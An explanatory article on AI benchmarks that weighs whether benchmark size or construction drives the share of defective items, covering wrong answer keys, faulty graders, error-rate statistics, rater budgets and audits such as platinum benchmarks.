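# Benchmark size and benchmark quality: whether scale or construction determines how many items are valid

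## Benchmark items, what makes them valid, and how errors are counted

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring procedure, that researchers use to measure and compare models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and regulators use those scores to decide what the model is fit for. Many benchmarks contain faulty questions, and the share varies greatly between benchmarks. People who build and use benchmarks disagree about why. Some trust large benchmarks more because a few bad questions among thousands barely affect the score, while others trust small ones because nobody can check thousands of questions carefully. Still others think size matters little and the share of bad questions depends on where the material came from and how the makers wrote and checked the answers.

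### The parts of a benchmark

*Best Practice* (2026) defines a test item as an individual question or problem in an evaluation, also called a "sample" or "example". It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. In benchmarks that test practical work, items are usually called tasks. A benchmark's size is its number of items, which ranges from a few dozen to well over ten thousand.

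Most items come with an answer key, which is the answer recorded as correct. A grader then compares the model's answer with the key. The grader may be a few lines of code that checks for an exact match, a program that runs tests on software the model has written, a second language model acting as judge, or a person. Exact matching is by far the most common method. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found it in 81.3% of them.

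GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems, has an item about four girls raising money for a carnival. Alexandra raises $430, and Kim raises $320 more than Alexandra. Sarah raises $300, and Maryam raises $400 more than Sarah. The total is 430 + 750 + 300 + 700, or $2,180, but the answer key has $2,280 because its worked solution adds 400 instead of Sarah's 300. Models therefore lose a point for the correct total and gain one for repeating the key's error. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) include the item in a collection of faulty questions in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They look for suspect items using statistical patterns in models' answers.

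One such item has little effect, but enough of them can change the order of a ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, moved from third-to-last to second place on GSM8K after the benchmark was revised.

### Sound items and sound tests

An item is valid when competent answers are scored as right and incompetent ones as wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a practical version of this standard: two experts in the subject, working separately, should agree on whether an answer passes. The carnival item fails because any two people who can add would agree that its answer key is wrong.

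Item validity differs from construct validity, which is the degree to which a benchmark's overall score supports claims about the phenomenon it represents. Nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly, so a benchmark stands in for it. In Bean and colleagues' terms, GSM8K represents the phenomenon of multi-step mathematical reasoning through a task (short answers to word problems) and a metric (exact match).

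A benchmark can have one kind of validity without the other. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with stable scores and clean internal checks whose items come from a popular tutorial site. The top-scoring models are those that trained on the site. Even if every answer key is right and every grader is fair, the scores reflect memory, while readers take them to reflect skill. Adding items from the same site would only measure memory more precisely. Conversely, grade-school word problems could be an excellent choice for testing arithmetic reasoning, and the carnival item would still be wrong.

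Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that professional standards for educational and psychological testing call for expert review of each item and a trial on a representative sample of test takers before a test goes into use. AI benchmarks have no such shared routine.

The two kinds of validity are sometimes hard to separate. MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, includes a question about what the term "American multiplication table" meant, and the keyed answer is an increase in the US population. Truong and colleagues trace the phrase to a remark a congressman made in 1846 and conclude that only someone who had read the right textbook chapter would recognise it. They classify the question as ambiguous, though their explanation treats it as failing to measure knowledge of foreign policy. Apart from such cases, whether size or construction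 determines the share of bad items is a question about item validity, and a benchmark with no bad items could still measure the wrong thing.

### Kinds of defect

The most obvious defect is a wrong answer key. In an MMLU econometrics item on the meaning of a parsimonious model, the option marked correct says that the model includes too many variables, which is the opposite of what the term means. Other items have no key, no correct option, or several correct options. In a high-school mathematics item on the factors of 36 − 9x², three of the four options multiply out to that expression, but only the fully factored one is marked correct, even though the question doesn't specify full factoring.

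Other defects are in the question itself. In one GSM8K item, Ezra has read 300 books in an hour, twice as many as Ahmed, and decides to read 150 more. The answer key gives their combined total as 675, which is based on Ahmed reading more as well. If Ahmed stopped, the total is 600, and the wording allows both interpretations. An item can also refer to a table, image or passage that is missing. One econometrics question describes its situation as "identical" to that of question 21, which is not included in the prompt. One of the answer options is that there is too little information to answer, which is correct for the item as it stands, but the grader marks it wrong.

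Corrupted text causes errors that can be hard to spot. One item in ThaiExam, a benchmark built from Thai examinations, is about the number of nouns in a passage. The correct answer is seven, but the software that converted the printed page into text misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar numeral for three, so the option marked correct now reads "three". In a college chemistry item, a hint became the first answer option and moved each real option down one place. The answer key was not updated, so it now marks the wrong answer.

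A faulty grader can make an item invalid even when its question and answer key are fine. On a GSM8K question whose answer is seven dollars, the grader that Truong and colleagues examined accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the prices in the question include cents. Anthropic describes a grader for CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, that required 96.124991… and penalised 96.12. Graders can also be too lenient. On one item of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, the grader passed any response that mentioned consulting a professional, whatever else the response contained.

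Grading faults can outnumber all other faults in a benchmark. Truong and colleagues had people inspect the first 100 GSM8K questions as run on HELM, a public leaderboard from Stanford, and found about 30 invalid. Of these, roughly one was ambiguous, one had a wrong answer key, and 28 were grading failures. Someone who checked only the questions and answer keys would have found about two invalid items. An error rate therefore depends on the grader as well as the benchmark, and the same questions would have a much lower error rate with a better grader.

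Benchmarks for agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out multi-step jobs, have more parts that can contain errors. Each item consists of an instruction, a reference solution, a grading script and an environment, the simulated computer on which the agent works. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, looked for disagreements between these parts in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. One instruction requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the grading script searches the list for a drug's ordinary name, so an agent that follows the instruction fails. In another item, the instruction names one data file but the reference solution reads a different one. Both items had passed several rounds of human review, and the benchmark's creators confirmed both defects.

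The environment can also be broken. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, give the example of a task that tells the agent to inspect a project's history with the program git, but the machine does not have git. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, counts an environment as broken only when the task is solvable in principle but the memory, storage, processor or network provided keeps a valid solution or the grader from running reliably.

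A duplicate of a good question has a correct answer key and a fair grader, so its score is accurate for that item. Auditors still remove duplicates because they make the same piece of knowledge count twice and the benchmark look larger than it is.

Auditors classify these defects differently. Truong and colleagues divide them into ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading issues. Wang and colleagues divide them into instruction, environment and evaluation defects, and count a wrong key as an evaluation defect. Tu and colleagues have a separate group for errors in the reference solution, but if a fault could belong to either that group or the instruction group, they assign it to the instruction group. Two auditors can therefore agree on which items are bad and still report different counts for each kind of defect, so these counts are comparable only within one audit.

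### Counts and rates

The error count is the number of defective items in a benchmark. The error rate is that number divided by the benchmark's size. Many audits report a discard rate, the share of items removed, which estimates the error rate.

Counts and rates of discarded items can give different impressions of a benchmark. In *QIMMA*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) screened benchmarks before using them in a leaderboard of the same name for Arabic-language models. They list 43 discarded items for FannOrFlop, a poetry benchmark, and 41 for MizanQA, a legal one. The counts are nearly equal, but FannOrFlop has 6,984 items and MizanQA has 1,769, so the discard rates are 0.6% and 2.3%.

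The number of defective items in a benchmark almost inevitably depends on its size. If every item has the same chance p of being defective, a benchmark of n items will contain about p × n defective ones, and doubling its size doubles the expected count. The count stays level only if the error rate falls as fast as the size grows, so a benchmark ten times as large would need a tenth of the error rate. Finding more errors in larger benchmarks is therefore not evidence that they are worse made. Whether the error rate rises, falls or stays the same as benchmarks grow is an open empirical question.

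### Rank correlation

A rank correlation can show whether error rates follow size by measuring how well the order of the benchmarks by size agrees with their order by error rate. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when a benchmark's place in one doesn't help predict its place in the other. Ranks suit this subject because benchmark sizes are so uneven that a single benchmark of 14,000 items could outweigh a dozen small ones in an ordinary correlation.

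The five benchmarks below are invented.

| Benchmark | Items | Defective items | Error rate | Rank by size | Rank by error rate | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 500 | 25 | 5% | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of benchmarks and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. For size and error rate, S is 20 and n is 5, so the correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0. But the number of defective items rises at every step from A to E, so its rank correlation with size is 1.

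With so few benchmarks, chance alone can produce an impressive correlation. Five benchmarks can be ranked in 120 orders, and 27 of those have a rank correlation of 0.5 or more with any given order, so randomly shuffled error rates would produce such a result more than a fifth of the time. A correlation across five or ten benchmarks is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than one across a hundred or more.

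### When an audit finds nothing

Some audits report an error rate of zero, which is stronger evidence of a low true rate for a large benchmark than for a small one. Suppose a method of making items produces defects independently with probability p. The chance that n items are all sound is then (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n. By this "rule of three", if n items contain no defects, the 95% confidence interval for the method's true defect rate runs from zero to about 3/n. The approximation is good for n above 30.

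The QIMMA audit discarded none of the 79 items in ArabLegalQA and none of the 522 in AraTrust. Both rates appear as 0.0%, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 3.8% for ArabLegalQA and only 0.6% for AraTrust. ArabLegalQA's zero is therefore weak evidence that it is better than MizanQA, which has a discard rate of 2.3%. A process that spoiled 2.3% of its items would still produce a clean set of 79 about one time in six, but a clean set of 522 only about once in 200,000 attempts.

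The true rate in this calculation is the defect rate of the process that made the items. The QIMMA team screened every item, so if their screening were perfect, ArabLegalQA would contain no defects and there would be nothing left to estimate about its 79 items. The 3.8% margin matters for the claim that ArabLegalQA's construction methods are better than MizanQA's. The calculation also assumes that defects arise independently. A conversion error like ThaiExam's can affect many items at once or none, in which case 79 clean items are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

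The rule also does not account for defects that the audit missed. Medical researchers commonly use it for drugs that caused no observed harm in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for reviewers, pairs it with the question of how thorough the search for harm was. Among the hundred GSM8K items on HELM, checking only the questions and answer keys would have missed about 28 of the 30 faulty items.

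## The case for large benchmarks: precision, and what precision cannot repair

A benchmark's items are a sample of the questions its makers could have used, so a model's score depends partly on which ones they happened to choose. The more items there are, the less this choice affects the score, whatever the subject. Large benchmarks can also cover rare topics that a small one would miss. A few bad items among thousands cancel out, as defenders of large benchmarks sometimes argue, but only if the models do about equally well on those items.

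### How precision grows with size

Suppose a model can answer a share p of all such questions. Its result on a randomly chosen item is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct answers on N items has a variance of Np(1 − p). Dividing that number by N to get a score divides its variance by N², which leaves p(1 − p)/N. The standard error is the square root of this:

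SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

If a model is right 80% of the time, its score has a standard error of 4 percentage points on 100 items and 0.4 percentage points on 10,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. About 95% of the time, the score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy.

The formula breaks down on very small benchmarks. A model that gets 20 out of 20 has a calculated standard error of zero, but its true accuracy could be well below 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the formula on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, and one of its examples is a tool-use test with 20 questions.

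### Telling two models apart

People mostly use scores to compare models, and both scores in a comparison are uncertain. If the models answered different items, the two variances add, and the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 times that of one score. If they answered the same items, some of the error cancels because a hard item tends to be hard for both. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models item by item across more than 100,000 pairs and found that the standard error of the gap was usually about the same as that of a single score.

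*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of items needed to compare two models. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the formula is N = 7.85 × V/δ², where δ is the gap and V is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on one item. If V is 1/9 and the gap is 3 percentage points, N is 969, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 items. The table below applies the formula to two models that are each right about 80% of the time, using Sida Wang's rule of thumb for the last column.

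| True gap | Items needed, different items for each model | Items needed, same items for both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 250 | 125 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 3,100 |
| 1 point | 25,000 | 12,600 |

Many published comparisons fall short of this. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, notes that a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise. It reanalyses a public comparison and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

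Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how this can mislead a buyer. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 mathematics problems. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and by 2.7 on MGSM, which has 2,500 school mathematics problems in several languages. Galleon's lead on MATH is the smallest of the three, but it is based on the most items and is the only one Miller can distinguish from chance. A buyer could still choose Dreadnought because it leads on two of the three benchmarks, and by wider margins.

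Real leaderboards have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which agents repair real software. The website for Sida Wang's paper, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the gap between two agents, so the gap has to be about 3.7 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In the leaderboard that Junlin Wang and colleagues used for their audit, the top 15 agents scored between 74.8% and 79.2%, so chance could explain most of their order.

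### Choosing a size

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) chose the size of *CRUXEval* by measuring this noise. Each item is a short Python function, and the model has to predict its output or find an input that would produce a given output. A language model wrote the functions and a computer ran them, so extra items took little work to make. The team repeatedly drew random sets of different sizes from about 1,700 candidates and checked how often a set reversed the known order of the larger and smaller versions of Code Llama. They found that 800 items were enough and used no more because a smaller benchmark is faster and cheaper to run. At that size, the choice of items added about 1.5 points of noise to a model's score, and random variation in the model's answers added about 0.2.

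A tester can also gain precision by running each model several times per item and averaging the results. Sida Wang calculates how large the gap between two models must be to be detectable on HumanEval when the models are right about half the time. It must be 11 points if the tester compares only overall scores, 8 points if the tester compares them item by item, and 2 to 4 points if the tester also averages repeated answers. But averaging doesn't reduce the variance that comes from which items happen to be in the benchmark. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly, averaging can remove at most two-thirds of the variance, and reducing the rest takes more items.

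Benchmarks for agents are often small because their tasks are expensive to build and run. Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work on the command line, has 89 tasks. Once models solve some of the tasks, the ordinary statistics apply. By the rule of thumb, two agents that each attempt the 89 tasks once and score near 80% must be more than 8 points apart to be distinguished from noise. One defence of small benchmarks is that nobody solves such tasks by guessing, so each success means a lot. Sida Wang accepts this for something like a famous open problem, where one solution would be impressive, but a test that hard usually ends in failure, and the tester learns nothing from it.

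A benchmark's item count can also overstate its precision. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when allowing for the shared passages. That makes DROP about as precise as a test of 1,000 unrelated questions.

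Some noise, such as that from the wording of the prompt or the choice of judge model, affects every item at once, so adding items does not average it out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The true standard errors would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

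### Rare topics

If a topic makes up 1% of a field, a random set of 500 items will have about five on it, and a set of 20,000 will have about 200. For a model that gets 80% of them right, the standard error on that topic is 18 percentage points with five items and 2.8 with 200. Small sets can miss rarer topics altogether. If a topic makes up 0.5% of the field, a random set of 100 items has a 60% chance of containing no items on it.

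This matters because models have uneven strengths. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that model rankings vary substantially between MMLU subjects. MMLU has roughly 250 items per subject, enough for a rough score in each. A 500-item benchmark with the same 57 subjects would have about nine items per subject.

Coverage still depends on where the items come from. MGSM's 2,500 items are 250 problems translated into several languages, so they cover no more mathematics than the original 250.

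### Whether errors wash out

All of this assumes that the items are valid. Let e be the benchmark's error rate, p the model's accuracy on valid items, and q the share of defective items on which the model gets the point anyway, for instance because its answer matches a wrong key. Its expected score is:

Observed score = (1 − e)p + eq

Adding items shrinks the standard error around this value but does not change the value. If q is zero, even a perfect model can't score above 1 − e. A score above that ceiling is a warning sign, because the model must be getting the point on some defective items. On a benchmark with a 10% error rate, a model that scores 95% must be getting the point on at least half of them.

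For two models, the expected gap is (1 − e)(p₁ − p₂) + e(q₁ − q₂). When both have the same q, the second term is zero, so the errors shrink the gap by a factor of 1 − e but don't change the models' order. A large benchmark with many errors can then rank models better than a small clean one.

In this example, two models score 95% and 92% on valid items. Benchmark A has 500 items and an error rate of 1%, while Benchmark B has 20,000 items and an error rate of 10%. The table treats the two scores as independent and gives the stronger model's lead.

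| Benchmark | Lead if neither model matches faulty keys | Lead if only the weaker model does, on 40% of defective items |
|---|---|---|
| A (500 items, 1% defective) | 2.97 points (1.8 standard errors) | 2.57 points (1.6 standard errors) |
| B (20,000 items, 10% defective) | 2.7 points (7.4 standard errors) | −1.3 points (−3.8 standard errors) |

If neither model matches faulty keys, B is clearly the better benchmark. Its gap is slightly narrower than A's, but it leaves almost no doubt about the order, while A's gap is not significant at the usual 5% level. If the weaker model matches 40% of the faulty keys, A still puts the models in the right order, though with even less certainty. B puts them in the wrong order, and its result would be statistically significant. If B had 200,000 items, its gap would still be −1.3 points, but it would be almost 12 standard errors from zero.

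The values of q can't differ by more than 100 points, so errors can reverse a true gap of at most e/(1 − e). That limit is about 1 point at an error rate of 1% and 11 points at 10%, however many items there are. A benchmark with many errors can therefore rank models reliably while they are far apart and stop ranking them reliably once the best ones are within a few points of each other.

### When models match faulty keys

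Guessing can't produce a 40-point difference in q between two strong models. Suppose a four-option question has a wrong key. A model that finds the true answer never picks the keyed option, and one that misses it picks the keyed option about a third of the time. If the two models in the example miss the true answer on 5% and 8% of such questions, they match about 1.7% and 2.7% of the faulty keys. This difference moves the gap on B by only a tenth of a point.

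Memorisation can produce a much larger difference. Many answer keys are public, and a model that has memorised them will repeat the wrong answers along with the right ones. If a language model wrote the keys, models trained on its output may share its mistakes. Graders can also favour some models. The GSM8K grader that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" favoured models that leave the cents off whole-dollar amounts.

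Models also matched faulty labels at very different rates on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller tested 34 image classifiers on the photographs whose labels they had corrected (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). The large model NASNet ranked first when scored against the original, wrong labels but 29th against the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had picked up the labellers' systematic mistakes, though the study does not establish how.

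Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of models on the full benchmark, because the corrected photographs made up only 2.9% of the set. Northcutt and colleagues then removed correctly labelled photographs at random to raise that share. At about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, while larger models still scored higher on the original labels. The version of ImageNet they used has 50,000 photographs, which keeps the standard error of a score below a quarter of a percentage point, but that precision does not correct for labelling mistakes.

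### What cleaning did to real scores

Junlin Wang and colleagues rescored five public leaderboards after removing the tasks that their automated auditor flagged. Four of the benchmarks test coding or command-line work (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench 2), and DABstep tests data analysis. Removing all flagged tasks raised scores by an average of 10.5 points, and by nearly 13 on DABstep. Removing only those with major defects still raised scores by several points.

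The auditor had seen the agents' test results, so it might have flagged tasks just because agents failed them, which would raise scores even if those tasks were sound. Junlin Wang and colleagues found that on most of the benchmarks it also flagged a fair number of tasks that agents passed. Human reviewers confirmed 23 of 25 major findings sampled from SWE-bench Verified. The auditor may still have been biased towards failed tasks, so defects may not account for the whole rise in scores.

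The evidence that defects put agents in the wrong order is weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three agents kept their places under both filters. Lower down, one agent rose eight places and another fell eight when all flagged tasks were removed, but these agents' scores were so close that removing any large group of tasks would probably have reordered them. The agent Warp rose seven places with all flagged tasks removed and fell four with only the major ones removed. On Terminal-Bench 2, one agent climbed from eleventh to fourth and another dropped from fifth to twelfth, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so shifts like these are hard to distinguish from chance.

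In *JAMMEval*, Sugiura, Maeda and colleagues (2026) repaired items as well as removing them. Reviewers checked each item twice in seven Japanese benchmarks of questions about images, which had 1,925 items in total. They corrected answer keys, clarified ambiguous questions, wrote replacements and deleted items they could not fix, leaving 1,592. The team then ran ten models on the old and new versions.

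| Benchmark | Mean accuracy, before → after | Gap between best and worst model, before → after | Rank correlation between old and new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-OCR-JA | 22.4% → 65.8% | 26.0 → 44.6 | 0.78 |
| JA-VLM-Bench | 64.1% → 64.9% | 28.7 → 53.1 | 0.88 |
| Heron-Bench | 46.9% → 62.2% | 43.0 → 48.9 | 0.95 |
| CVQA-JA | 62.6% → 65.3% | 58.0 → 56.7 | 0.96 |
| JA-Multi-Image-VQA | 66.5% → 71.1% | 61.2 → 52.8 | 0.99 |
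| JDocQA | 42.5% → 68.8% | 35.3 → 41.7 | 0.77 |
| JGraphQA | 82.5% → 85.7% | 23.2 → 23.5 | 1.00 |

Accuracy rose on all seven, but the two largest gains have other explanations. CC-OCR-JA originally required models to copy out all the text in a picture, while the new version has short questions. In JDocQA, the team cut questions about several images down to the first image. Those two benchmarks also have the lowest rank correlations. On the other five, accuracy rose by between 1 and 15 points and the order of the models changed little, as the formula predicts when q is similar for all models.

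Even Heron-Bench's 15-point gain probably didn't come entirely from removing errors. If models had scored zero on the defective items, removing those items would have raised accuracy and widened the gap between models in the same proportion. Accuracy rose by a third and the gap by only a seventh, so the rewritten questions were probably easier as well.

Scores also varied less from one run to the next on all seven benchmarks. But repeated runs use the same items, so this variation doesn't include the error that comes from which items happen to be in the set. On the new version of JA-VLM-Bench, a model's score typically varied by 0.8 points between runs, but with only 49 items, its standard error is almost 7 points. Sugiura and colleagues preferred rewriting items to deleting them because some of the benchmarks had fewer than 100 items to start with, and removing more would have made their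 scores even noisier.

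## The case for small, checked benchmarks: scale paid for with cheaper labels

Sugiura and colleagues' reviewers checked each of 1,925 items twice. Checking MMLU's 14,000 questions as carefully would take about seven times the work, which few teams can pay for. Defenders of small benchmarks argue that a team with a fixed budget can check many items lightly or a few items well, so larger benchmarks should have higher error rates.

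### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a team can afford 10,000 checks, a tenth of its draft items are defective, and each check finds half of the remaining defects. The table shows what the team gets for its money. The last two columns give the largest true gap between two models that the remaining defects could reverse, and the smallest gap that can be distinguished from chance when both models score near 80%.

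| Checks per item | Items | Error rate | Largest gap defects could reverse | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5% | 5.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 2 | 5,000 | 2.5% | 2.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.3% | 0.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01 points | 2.5 points |

With one check per item, the benchmark is very precise, but in the worst case its defects affect the results far more than chance does. Five checks per item nearly remove that risk and still leave 2,000 items. Going from five checks to ten halves the number of items with almost no further benefit, so even under these assumptions the best benchmark is fairly large.

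The calculation assumes that checks are independent. If every checker misreads an ambiguous question in the same way, the tenth check finds no more than the first. It also assumes that all teams have the same budget, but a rich team can make a benchmark that is both large and well checked, and a small benchmark may have had no checking. Some checks are also nearly free, as with CRUXEval's computer-generated answers. By this argument, larger benchmarks should have higher error rates only if checking budgets grow more slowly than the number of items.

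### More items or more raters

Spending on each item matters differently when people disagree about the right answer, such as whether a comment is toxic. Benchmark makers usually collect three to five ratings per item and keep the most common one. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace this practice to research on labelling training data, where labels serve a different purpose. They used a simulation to find the best way to divide a budget between N items and K raters per item.

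The simulation is fitted to real ratings, including 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity and 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety (DICES). Each simulated item has its own probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a rater calls it toxic. The simulated human raters and model A answer according to those probabilities. Model B's probabilities are mixed with random noise, so B is worse by design. The team measured how reliably each way of splitting the budget between items and raters per item revealed the difference between the models, with budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and 1 to 500 raters per item.

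The best split depended on the scoring method. One method counts how often the model's answer matches the raters' majority vote on an item. Another, called total variation, compares the full distribution of the model's answers with that of the human answers. For the case where noise made up 30% of model B's probabilities, the table gives the smallest budget that revealed the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

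| Dataset | Majority vote: ratings needed | Best raters per item | Total variation: ratings needed | Best raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 answer categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 answer categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

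Majority voting discards most of the information that extra raters add. If 60% of people call one comment toxic and 95% call another toxic, both get the same label. Extra responses also help the worse model. With enough of them, its most common answer is usually right too, and the gap between the models closes. Having fewer items also makes the scores noisier. The exception in the table has 12 answer categories, so a single rating is a poor guide to the most common answer.

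Total variation requires many raters because one person's answer provides almost no information about how opinion divides. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty conclude from these results that three to five raters are often too few, more than ten are often necessary, and about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

Taken literally, though, these results make 120 raters on about eight comments the best design for the toxicity data. That design works in the simulation because model B is equally noisy on every item. But real models do well on some topics and badly on others, and eight comments can't cover many topics. The confidence intervals for total variation were also narrowest with ten raters or fewer, so the advice depends on the statistical test. Pandita and colleagues did not check their results against new ratings because their lab couldn't afford to collect them.

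Findings from other work on this trade-off are also mixed. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that up to 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible on a fixed budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. Raters also have habits, such as strictness, that carry over between items. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the best number of raters for DICES rose from 40 to 100 on one measure, and the total budget rose as well.

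Most benchmark questions have one correct answer and an exact-match grader, so they are closer to the majority-vote case, where having more items is usually better. But the simulation doesn't include wrong answer keys that a model might memorise. A stray human rating makes both models' scores less accurate without favouring either. The case for careful checking therefore depends on how many real defects the checking finds.

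### Platinum benchmarks

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored highly, to make "platinum" versions clean enough that a perfect model would score 100%. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and corrected the answer key where only the key was wrong.

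| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Removed | Key corrected | Share defective | Share of models' errors due to defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (arithmetic) | 159 | 9 | 0 | 5.7% | 90% |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 109 | 9 | 0 | 8.3% | 93% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 174 | 3 | 3 | 3.4% | 89% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 10.0% | 77% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 9.0% | 48% |
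| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 0.7% | 5% |
| Logical Deduction | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Object Counting | 200 | 9 | 0 | 4.5% | 24% |
| Navigate (logic) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TabFact (tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 15.0% | 75% |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 66 | 6 | 28.8% | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 36.0% | 82% |
| DROP (reading) | 250 | 41 | 6 | 18.8% | 77% |
| Winograd WSC (common sense) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 2.5% | 10% |
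| VQA v2.0 (images) | 600 | 352 | – | 58.7% | – |

In GSM8K, SVAMP, VQA v2.0 and TabFact, the share of defective questions was larger than the share that leading models reportedly got wrong. On GSM8K, for example, the best reported accuracy was 96.8%, an error rate of 3.2%, while 9% of the sampled questions were defective. About half of the models' errors on GSM8K were genuine, although developers had treated the last few percent of errors on such benchmarks as noise and moved on to harder tests.

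The GSM8K figures also show that models can still get the expected answer to a defective question. On average, models made 10.1 errors on the original 300 questions and 5.2 on the cleaned 274, so they must have been marked correct on roughly four-fifths of the questions that Vendrow and colleagues removed. They may have guessed the intended meaning or seen the answers before. A strict reviewer would count those questions as defective, but most of them barely affected the scores.

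The reviewers didn't look at questions that every model answered as the key did, so they will have missed defects that fooled all the models in the same way. The VQA v2.0 count, however, is too high, because the benchmark's questions come in pairs, with the same question asked about two similar images, and Vendrow and colleagues dropped both if either was ambiguous. As few as half of the 352 rejected questions may have been ambiguous.

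Cheap labour explains some of the defects. SQuAD2.0 includes questions that the passage can't answer, to test whether a model will decline to answer. A crowd worker wrote one of them, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", by changing "is" to "isn't" in an existing question. Vendrow and colleagues worked with samples because some of the benchmarks were too large to clean carefully. The VQA v2.0 validation set alone has more than 200,000 questions.

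Their results are weaker evidence that small benchmarks are cleaner to begin with. SingleEq supplied only 109 questions, and 8.3% of them were defective. Only 0.7% of the high-school mathematics questions were defective, and those come from MMLU, which is far larger. Expert authors don't guarantee clean questions either. *HLE-Verified* (2026) rechecked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test written by specialists. Only 668 passed unchanged. The reviewers revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain, and models' accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 10 points on the new version.

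Checking can also introduce errors. Vendrow and colleagues reviewed a set of MMLU questions, 100 of which were also in MMLU-Redux, a subset of MMLU that 14 experts had re-annotated. The two teams disagreed on one question, where an MMLU-Redux expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Smaller without being cleaner

A benchmark can also be too large because many of its items don't help rank models. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) automatically removed three kinds of item. They cut all but a random tenth of the questions that seven leading open models all answered correctly with high confidence. They cut questions that all seven could answer from the options alone, since the models had probably seen them in training. They also thinned out groups of near-identical questions.

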